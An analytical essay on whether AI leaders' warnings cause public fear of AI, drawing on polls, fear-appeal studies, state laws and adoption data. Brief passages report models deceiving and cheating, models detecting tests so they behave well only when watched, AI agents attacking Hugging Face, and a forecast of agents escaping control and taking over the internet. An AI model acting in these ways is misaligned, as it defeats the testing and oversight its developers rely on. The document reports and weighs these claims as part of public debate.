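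### Warning before proof

Governments need years to pass and implement laws, and workers need years to train for new careers. Suppose a law takes three years, and nobody can prove a danger exists until one year before the harm begins. If the government waits for proof, its law will take effect two years after the harm begins. In 2025, Amodei applied this reasoning to jobs and urged lawmakers to prepare at once.

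Anthropic has warned that AI could soon begin recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company asked the frontier labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors. Preparing is a much smaller burden than slowing down, so the request is reasonable even if the critics are right to doubt the forecast.

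Huang told policymakers in July not to restrict the technology because of scenarios that have not happened. The best argument for his advice is that "warn before proof" sets no limit on what people may claim, since anyone can invent a catastrophe and say that waiting for proof would be too dangerous. The inequality d × L > C makes this problem worse, because even a far-fetched story satisfies it when L is the death of everyone alive.

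Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows that a warning given early enough to help can turn out to be wrong. Students choose a speciality years before they practise it, so he had to speak before anyone could prove him right if he wanted to help them, and he was wrong about the jobs.

However, Huang also warns of harm before there is proof of it. He says that fear will leave the United States behind in the use of AI, and he wants leaders to change course before that happens. He can hardly object to a warning just because it is early. He needs a standard that separates good warnings from bad ones, and Amodei has offered something like it.

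In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei asks people to discuss AI risks without treating doom as inevitable, to admit that they may be wrong, and to keep government action as narrow as possible. Much like Huang, he complains that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He also rejects the theory that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power, which he considers a vague argument that its supporters mistake for proof. He worries about AI because developers have already seen models deceive, cheat and behave in other ways that nobody intended.

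He holds that stronger policies need stronger evidence. In January he wanted limited rules while people learned whether there was a case for more, and he thought much more significant action would require better evidence of a concrete and imminent danger. This answers the worry about the inequality reasonably well, because a speculative danger can justify a minor precaution, such as publishing test results, without justifying a burdensome one.

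By September he was asking for more because, he said, AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He conceded that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he feared that a more capable group of agents with the same faults might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

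The takeover is extrapolated from an attack that did happen, and Huang is entitled to ask what supports the extrapolation. But Amodei named a starting point, a mechanism and a period from March to September 2027, so readers can dispute each one. Coxon's statement that AI could kill everyone by 2030 gives them much less to examine. He did tell Axios that models now detect when researchers are testing them, which matters because a model that behaves well only during tests will pass them. The observation is useful, but it falls far short of showing that AI could kill everyone.

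Amodei thinks warnings can also arrive too early to be useful. He believes the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from models that weak. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models are capable enough to study, and he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He favours slowing down once researchers have something to investigate but before the danger is out of control, a narrow period whose beginning and end nobody can be sure of.

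### When a warning is heeded

If people respond to a warning and prevent the harm, it can look as though the danger was never there. Amodei (2026) gives the reasoning for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, although he is explaining why he builds AI, not how to judge old forecasts. He rejects the idea that AI development is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. The danger depends on what developers and governments do, so a forecast can change the outcome it predicts.

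Huang relies on the same reasoning when he says that Hinton ignores all the people working to prevent a catastrophe. If those people succeed, Hinton will look foolish, even if his warnings persuaded some of them to do the work. Huang told Klein that none of Hinton's predictions had come true, but a predicted catastrophe can fail to happen either because Hinton was wrong or because people took enough care.

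Anyone who predicts a disaster, however far-fetched, can claim to have been right if it happens and to have prevented it if it doesn't. The claim of prevention deserves to be taken seriously only when someone can identify the precaution that made the difference and explain how it worked.

It doesn't rescue the radiology forecast, because no precaution explains why hospitals went on wanting radiologists.

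Cases where people did not take enough care provide better evidence. Bengio writes that years or even decades ago, researchers predicted most of the harms now appearing in leading models. The Hugging Face attack is the kind of case he means. It supports warnings that agents may escape their developer's control. It is much weaker evidence for warnings about extinction, because someone who correctly predicts a small accident can still be wrong about how severe the next one will be.

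### Warning from inside a lab

Amodei believes that giving up on AI would deprive people of its benefits or let authoritarian governments build it first, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to build it carefully while telling the public about the risks. Bengio has concluded that people who put safety first should leave the frontier labs.

He presents this partly as a confession. For years he played down colleagues' concerns, telling himself that any catastrophe was remote and that somebody else would find a solution in time. He now calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that he believed whatever let him continue the work he loved. He admits that lab employees have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he argues that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with preparing the next model for release.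 He can also offer them an alternative at LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to design safer AI and is hiring.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He left because he expected competition to make companies cut corners later, and he thought excessive fear of OpenAI and China was helping people at the lab justify pressing on. His resignation is therefore evidence of how worried he was, not of misconduct at Anthropic. He gave up Anthropic shares he would have received two months later, though he still owned a stake in OpenAI. Hubinger and Marks share his view of the danger but still work at Anthropic, so people who agree about the risk can disagree about whether to leave.

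Bengio thinks the heads of the labs contradict themselves. He writes that Amodei and Altman recently gave speeches to the UN Security Council very similar to his own, and then continued to race. He doesn't think they act as if they believe they have a choice. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but observes that he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that if Amodei is right about the danger, he should be pushing for much stronger regulation than a federal transparency law.

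Amodei replies that other companies would still build powerful AI without Anthropic, but less carefully. He hopes to start a "race to the top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers, so rivals copy them to compete. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. He admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

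The argument is coherent, but Anthropic's presence reduces the danger only if it improves other companies' behaviour more than it speeds them up. Nobody has measured that, and the story about recruits is Amodei's own account of one side of the comparison. The promise to stop is also hard to rely on, because the people who would have to change their minds have strong reasons not to, a trap Bengio says he fell into himself.

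Amodei has moved some way towards his critics. Karpf objected in September that embedded evaluators would lack independence without a government to back them, since they might depend on Anthropic's funders for their pay or hope to work at Anthropic. In November Amodei proposed legislation to require audits and embedded evaluators and to limit how fast AI could improve itself. He also announced voluntary steps, including a delay in training Anthropic's next model. A law would address part of Karpf's objection, but it would still matter who employed the evaluators and whether they could stop a company from proceeding.

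Huang and Bengio both think that a company that can't control its technology should stop, and both find it strange that the labs continue while describing the danger. Huang concludes that the companies exaggerate, while Bengio thinks the danger is real and that competition and self-deception keep people working. Coxon's description of his former colleagues fits Bengio's explanation better. In a statement that Bengio quotes, Coxon recalls an atmosphere of near resignation, in which people accepted that the race would happen and tried to make their own part of it as safe as they could.

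## Are the warnings what frightens the public?

Huang is claiming both that AI frightens the public and that the leaders who warn about it are the cause. Polls leave little doubt that Americans are worried. The cause is much harder to show, because pollsters rarely ask where a fear came from, and the best-known warnings came at about the same time as new products, layoffs and accidents that could have worried people anyway.

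### How worried Americans are

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought the pace was too fast. The poll ran from 24 to 28 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

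Someone can think that without being afraid. Quinnipiac University asked about fear more directly the same month: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which add up to the 73% reported in headlines. But the words "could potentially" cover even small risks, so a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sensibly choose "somewhat concerned".

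Fewer people think extinction is likely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and still ranked other issues higher. Either they didn't fully believe their answer or they thought nothing could be done about it.

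*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys from 2026 and finds that negative views of AI outnumber positive ones in each. The wording affects the size of the gap. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found 52% more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned, while 37% chose a middle answer. Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in their daily lives, and 55% chose harm against 34% for good. When Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults in October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

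Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random. He left out polls from panels that anyone can join, citing one that found 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to a random sample and found 3%. YouGov, which has the longest run of questions about AI and extinction, uses a panel that people can join, so its trends are more trustworthy than its individual percentages.

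### When the concern rose

Pew Research Center has asked Americans almost every year how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel, and it reports their answers in *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
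| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but the 2022 result is so close to the 2021 one that the wording probably made little difference. Nearly all of the rise came between the surveys of December 2022 and summer 2023.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and millions of people tried it in the following months. Several prominent warnings came in the same period. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Altman and Amodei all signed it. The timing is consistent with Huang's explanation,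 but it is equally consistent with people being unsettled by their first encounter with a machine that could hold a conversation.

Polls from those months help separate the two. AI Impacts, a research project that collects surveys about AI, lists a Monmouth University telephone poll of 805 people from January 2023. Of those polled, 55% were already worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and 73% thought it would hurt jobs and the economy. Their worries may have come from films or earlier warnings, but the letter, Hinton's resignation and the statement all came later.

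On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In November, YouGov put the same question to 1,989 adults, and the share was 43%. The extinction statement came out between these two polls and had no visible effect on the share of Americans who were worried. The pause letter came out before both polls, so it could already have frightened people by the first one.

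The best evidence for Huang's claim from that year comes from Britain. YouGov had been asking for six years when it found a sudden 10-point rise in the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. It linked the rise to both the extinction statement and the spread of ChatGPT. Concern in Britain may have responded differently than elsewhere. The warnings may also have led more people to name AI as a threat without making them much more anxious about it.

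Pew's figure was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, although warnings became more frequent and more specific after 2023, including Amodei's 2025 forecast about entry-level jobs. If warnings were steadily frightening people, the figure should have kept climbing over that period. This counts against a simple version of Huang's claim, but Pew's question doesn't distinguish mild unease from terror, so people who were already concerned could have become far more so without changing the result.

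Other pollsters did find a change in 2026. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes to AI cooled after improving for two years, particularly among young adults. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and that nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 thought so. Gallup did this survey in early May, before the summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation, so those events cannot explain the change. Warnings in general don't easily explain the trend either, because opinion improved over the previous two years while people were hearing plenty of them.

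By September more people were worried about extinction, but the increase differed by political group. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, while it went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If warnings alone had caused the increase, conservatives should have become more worried too, unless they heard fewer warnings or believed them less. Trump opposed slowing AI down, so people on each side may have judged the same warnings partly by their politics. The gap looks recent, since Clearer Thinking, which publishes studies of how people reason, analysed October 2025 data on 16 concerns about AI and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern.

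People who were alarmed in September could have been reacting to the warnings or to the attack on Hugging Face itself, but some news reports treated that month's polls as proof that the warnings were the cause. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took a Politico poll to mean that most Americans believed AI leaders who said their technology could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described a result as coming "in the wake of warnings from industry figures".

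Quinnipiac polled Americans before and after the Hugging Face disclosure, Coxon's post and Amodei's call for a slowdown. In March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, 53% did. Talk of extinction hardly changed what people expected AI to do to their own lives, though it may well have made them more anxious about extinction that autumn.

### What people say they worry about

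People had reasons for disliking AI before its leaders warned them about it. In November 2021, Pew Research Center asked Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI to explain why in their own words. They mentioned job losses most often, ahead of surveillance, hacking and privacy (*How Americans think about artificial intelligence*).

Jobs are still near the top of the public's worries about AI. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He could see the threat to his job without a chief executive's warning.

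But electricity can matter even more. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 29% gave higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% chose blackouts and 21% job losses. The poll also asked whether people would accept a data centre near their home, which may have made them think of electricity. Still, a calmer tone from Anthropic would not relieve this fear. Huang partly acknowledged the problem in June, when he told Boak that the United States was "woefully behind in energy production".

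Catastrophe ranks low when pollsters ask about several harms together. In a March 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 84% who were concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy and 76% about government surveillance. In September, Quinnipiac found that 52% of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Warnings about AI's misuse for bioweapons or cyberattacks could have contributed to that result, but so could ordinary experience of scams and fake images.

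Huang also objects to talk of conscious machines. Clearer Thinking's participants were less worried about AI suffering than about any of the other 15 concerns, so such talk probably frightens very few people.

His case is stronger on jobs, where people are much gloomier about the country than about themselves. Nearly eight in ten Americans in the Gallup survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, and 6% expected it to increase the number. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 41% of workers were worried about losing their own job or hours to AI. YouGov's figure for workers was 34% or 35% in each of four polls from July 2023 onwards. People know their own job from experience but can judge the national job market only by what they read and hear, so forecasts like Amodei's could explain some of the wider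 pessimism, alongside reports of actual layoffs.

Quinnipiac found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This complicates Huang's claim, because those leaders are supposed to be the ones frightening the public. People could still be frightened by a warning from someone they distrust, because a manufacturer who calls his own product dangerous seems to be speaking against his interests. But the distrust may also have come first, and people may fear AI partly because of who is building it.

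Fear of extinction seems to be more common among people who follow AI. YouGov found that 63% of Americans who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults in which 36% had this concern, rising to 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. People who follow AI closely hear more warnings, which supports Huang's view that the warnings cause the fear. But he also says that fear keeps people away from AI, and the people who used it most were the most afraid of extinction.

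### Why Asia is more hopeful

Huang blamed doomers when Allen asked him why Asia is more optimistic about AI. The comparison is appealing because the technology is much the same everywhere, so if Americans fear it more, something about America should explain the difference.

Attitudes to AI do differ by region, but Asia is not the only hopeful one. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Worldwide, excitement and nervousness were nearly equal, and often the same people felt both. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup, working with Microsoft, found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, with the United States, Egypt and Palestine the exceptions.

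Gallup calls the pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West" because in most of the world, people feel better about AI where more of them use it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all rank near the top for worry. Their worry makes a purely American explanation less likely, but it doesn't refute Huang, because the warnings reach those countries too, mostly in English.

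Low trust in government is a good rival explanation for the public's fear of AI. ISCA's *Attitude Toward AI Use* reports that Southeast Asian countries are more optimistic than the United States and Europe about what AI will do for their work and economies, and have the most trust in their governments to regulate it. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people who are more enthusiastic about AI generally trust their own country more to regulate it. Among Americans, 44% trusted their country to regulate AI and 47% did not. Only 22% of Greeks trusted theirs, and Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that about half of Greek adults are more concerned than excited about AI.

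If trust explains the difference, Americans would be less anxious about AI under rules they believed in. Relying on existing law, as Huang prefers, would then do little to calm them, though the outside auditors he supports might. The influence could also run the other way, since people who like AI may be more willing to trust whoever oversees it.

General unhappiness may also contribute to fear of AI. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup senior scientist who wrote *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026), told Gault that people who already live with a lot of worry and stress may react to AI with more worry and stress. He was discussing Egypt and Palestine, where Amodei's warnings are an unlikely cause of the anxiety.

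Comparisons between countries depend heavily on the question and on who answers it. Ipsos puts Latin America among the more excited regions, but Pew found in 2025 that about half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited. Ipsos does much of its work online, and its respondents in poorer countries tend to be richer and more urban than the population. Countries that are hopeful about AI in general are less hopeful about its effect on jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about work and inequality across a 37-country Pew survey.

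The international evidence shows that people can live with AI without fearing it as much as Americans do. It can't show that Americans would fear it as little if the warnings stopped. Testing that would require measuring how often people in each country hear the warnings. Gallup measured awareness of AI, use, feelings, expected effects and trust, but not exposure to warnings.

### What happens when people read a warning

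An experiment can separate the effect of a warning from the effects of everything else that happened the same month. The researcher decides at random who reads the warning, so the groups should differ only in what they have read.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (published in the journal PNAS in 2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how news headlines about AI affect people's concern about its risks. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose their hypotheses after seeing the data. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society, or emphasised its benefits, and then rated how concerned they were about different risks.

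The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, so Huang is right on the narrow point that even a headline warning of extinction can raise the fear of it. But people remained much more concerned about immediate harms, such as bias in AI systems, whichever headlines they had read. Critics had often said that talk of doomsday would distract the public from existing problems, and Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether it did. They found that reading about extinction did not make people less concerned about immediate harms.

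The flat line in Pew's surveys suggests that we can't add up the effect of one headline over hundreds of headlines and conclude that warnings explain most of the public's fear. Outside an experiment, people also hear Huang and others tell them not to worry, and many have now heard the warnings so often that another one tells them nothing new. In the experiments, participants gave their views on the risks shortly after reading. Researchers did not follow up to see whether the concern lasted or whether it caused the harm Huang cares about, by stopping people from using AI.

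### Fear with something to do about it

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. Psychologists have studied such messages since the 1950s, mainly in health. The best-known explanation of when fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992 in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*.

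In Witte's model, people who receive a warning first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and ask themselves whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. People who answer yes to both questions try to control the danger, for example by making a doctor's appointment. The others try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

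This is close to Huang's distinction between warning and scaring. It also offers him a better argument than his usual one, because in Witte's model even an accurate message can fail if it gives people no way to act on it.

Frightening messages appear to work better than the model would lead us to expect. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering 27,372 people. It compared the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of people who received a fear appeal with those of people who received a less frightening message or none at all. The average effect was modest but consistent. The groups' averages differed by 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29), where the standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. This means that the average person who received a fear appeal moved further towards the recommended response than about 61% of the comparison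 group.

Messages worked better when they told people they could do something about the threat, as Witte would expect. But messages without that reassurance still had some effect, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) had reached a conclusion closer to Witte's in *Threatening communication*. They included only experiments that varied both the threat and the response and measured what people actually did. In those experiments, a threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond. The two reviews disagree partly because Tannenbaum and colleagues used a large body of mixed evidence, while Peters and colleagues used only six better-targeted studies.

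Coxon's warning of extinction met Witte's conditions for lab employees, who could act on it, but not for most of the people who saw it. Witte's model predicts that those people would put the warning out of their minds or dismiss Coxon. The voters who expected extinction but ranked other issues higher fit this prediction, if they meant what they told the pollster.

Other evidence suggests that people do accept a response when someone offers one. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. People who were trying to avoid the subject would be unlikely to support such specific measures in such numbers, although it is easy to agree with a pollster.

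Amodei's warning about entry-level white-collar jobs concerns a more specific group, and new graduates can see at once that it applies to them. It is less obvious what they should do, because the tax policies Amodei discusses are for governments, and graduates who want a safer career have to guess which careers are safer. Some might avoid the subject. Others might give up on software engineering, which is the outcome Huang fears. In Witte's terms, those who do are responding to the danger as they understand it, not panicking. Whether they are making a mistake depends on whether the forecast is right.

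Huang himself uses good fear appeals. "Someone who uses AI is going to take your jobs," he told Allen, as The Next Web reports. The threat is personal, and the response is something most people can start today. In June he had given Boak the matching advice to "just go engage it." He also compared AI with cars, which people portrayed as killing children until society built pavements and crossings and stopped children playing in the road. He meant that societies adapt to new technology, but his example also shows fear leading to sensible precautions that telling parents to be less frightened would not have produced.

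Findings from health campaigns apply only partly to AI. Smokers can lower their own risk by quitting, which doctors know works, but no individual can lower their own risk of extinction from AI, and experts disagree about which policies would lower everyone's. People may therefore feel less able to respond to AI warnings than to the health messages in these studies, which would make the avoidance Witte described more likely.

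Health researchers also usually measure whether people follow the advice, whereas Huang is worried about a side effect. A campaign that persuaded people to support safety audits would count as a success in Tannenbaum's analysis even if it also put them off using AI at work. Her finding that fear appeals don't backfire therefore doesn't show that he is wrong about adoption.

The research does bear on Huang's request for a calmer tone. People in the comparison groups often received a milder message about the same threat, and on average it influenced them less. A lab that tones down an accurate warning should expect fewer people to act on it, unless the lab also makes clearer what they can do.

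## What the warnings have achieved and what fear has cost

A few of the precautions urged in warnings about AI were in place by December 2026. Three American states had passed laws on the most capable models, six countries and ten companies had signed an international declaration, and Anthropic had put off training its next model.

### State laws and the Paris Call

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The payments news site The Paypers compares them in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster explains the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a declaration, not a law, and its signers include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

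| Measure | Date | Main duties or promises | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days | No independent audits |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No independent audits |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | Audits begin only in 2028 |
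| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents | No deadlines or common risk limits; the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign |

The state laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. Each company writes its own safety framework, so a company that sets a low standard can obey the law and still release a dangerous model. Auditors could at least catch a company that breaks its own rules, but only Illinois requires audits. If AI agents become able to take over the internet as soon as Amodei fears, the first mandatory audits will come too late.

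The warnings influenced SB 53, which California passed in 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, and the incidents it lists include a model evading its developer's control. No AI agent had done anything on that scale when the law passed, so legislators must have taken the scenario from people who predicted it.

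But Hinton and Bengio had supported an earlier and stricter California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. The warnings helped put loss of control over AI on the agenda, but the state settled for requiring disclosure.

The causes of the later measures are harder to identify, because OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 that same month, but the legislature had to pass it first, so the attack probably had little effect on its contents. The Paris Call came four months after the disclosure, and its promise to share alerts about serious incidents could as easily be a response to the attack as to anything Amodei or Hinton said.

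The Illinois law, the only one with audits, and the Paris Call both came in the month of Huang's Axios interview or later. If the warnings were meant to bring about precautions, that work was unfinished when he was reported as saying it was done.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

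The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every 14 to 21 that Anthropic waits. The estimate is plausible because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its competitors have not promised to stop.

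The estimate covers only the training delay. The pause on releases could do more good while it lasts, because it keeps the model away from malicious users. Six weeks of security work could also do more good than a six-week delay alone if it keeps someone from stealing the next model.

Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay. The delay fits the concerns he has expressed in public, but a chief executive who is worried about his own product can delay it without warning anyone else. His worry probably explains both the delay and the warnings. Coxon's resignation and Bengio's appeal to lab employees may have added some pressure, though only people inside Anthropic could say how much.

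### Protection for people who lose their jobs

The warnings about jobs have led to less. None of the four measures in the table helps a person whose job disappears. Americans still rely on older protections. The federal WARN Act of 1988 generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Unemployment insurance then replaces part of the lost wages, in most states for up to 26 weeks.

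Both schemes help people who already have a job, but Amodei's forecast was about entry-level work. A graduate who can't find a job gets no notice and usually no insurance. Companies can also shrink without layoffs, by freezing hiring or not replacing people who leave. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that counts of AI layoffs miss these cuts, and the WARN Act doesn't cover them either.

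Employers have also done little to prepare their staff. Smith (2026) reports in *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* that 63% of the state's AI-using businesses had made no operational changes to support the technology and 16% had trained their current staff. Nationally, 26% of employees told Gallup in August 2026 that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI. Amodei's forecast of job losses is among the most specific warnings from the industry, yet the country has hardly prepared for it, though that will not matter much if the forecast is wrong.

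### Has fear slowed the use of AI?

Huang's main charge is that frightening talk keeps workers and companies from using AI, but companies are using more of it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Lichtenberg reports that the bureau's figure had reached 25.0% by the start of December 2026. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover AI in "any business function", so these figures are comparable with each other but not with older ones.

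Counting every business equally makes AI use look rarer than it is, because most businesses are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to a longer set of Census Bureau questions about AI and found that 18% of firms used it last winter. When firms were weighted by number of employees, the share was 32%. Only about 10% of the businesses the bureau contacted replied, so firms interested in AI may be overrepresented.

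Rising AI use doesn't refute Huang, since it might have risen faster without the warnings. The bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to be using AI in six months, so the rise can be compared with their expectations. In autumn 2023, firms' answers implied that use would grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper described by TechInformed. By the end of 2025, firms' expectations were close to actual use. In the latest figures, use was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

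This comparison could detect fear that grew after firms made their plans, but not fear they already had. During the six months it covers, which included the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's post and Amodei's call for a slowdown, firms adopted AI faster than they had planned. Those events may have frightened the public, but they did not visibly deter businesses.

The 28.2% of establishments that expect to use AI within six months is almost certainly the expected total, a rise of about three points. Lichtenberg writes "another 28.2%", which would mean that the total was about to double, but the bureau puts the question to every business, including those that already use AI. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* gives the question's wording.

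The bureau asks firms with no plans to use AI why they have none. Smith reports that among those in North Carolina, 63% said AI was not applicable to their business, 22% cited a lack of knowledge, 22% privacy or security, 13% immature technology and 7% the expense. These figures cover only one state, but North Carolina is within about one point of the national average on every main measure of AI use.

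The differences between industries suggest that most firms that answered "not applicable" meant it, though some may have been avoiding the subject. Nationally, 38% of information businesses used AI, compared with 9% in construction and 5% in agriculture, and a roofing contractor has fewer uses for a language model than a publisher does. Some of the firms that cited a lack of knowledge may have heard frightening things about AI, but a calmer account of the risks wouldn't teach them what they need to know, which is what AI can do for them.

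### Workers who have AI and leave it alone

Workers' own use of AI is a better test of Huang's claim than company adoption, because a company may buy AI tools that its staff refuse to use. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 16% of American employees used AI at work daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. About half said their organisation had adopted it.

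*AI in the Workplace*, by Andy Kemp of Gallup, examines why people don't use the AI available to them at work. It uses a February 2026 survey of 23,717 employees to compare people who never use these tools with people who use them occasionally.

| Reason | Never use it | Use it infrequently |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to work the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Concerned about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
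| Ethically opposed to AI | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe it can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Most of these answers have nothing to do with doom. In a Fortune (2026) story about the survey, a lawyer named Bloch said she had tried AI for legal research and found that it made things up. She worried that judges would punish colleagues who relied on it.

Some of the ethical opposition to AI could be an effect of the warnings. People may object to AI because companies trained it on artists' work without permission, because it uses so much electricity, because it may replace their colleagues or because they think it could kill everyone. Kemp doesn't break the figure down by reason. One follow-up question asking objectors why they object would settle much of the argument about adoption.

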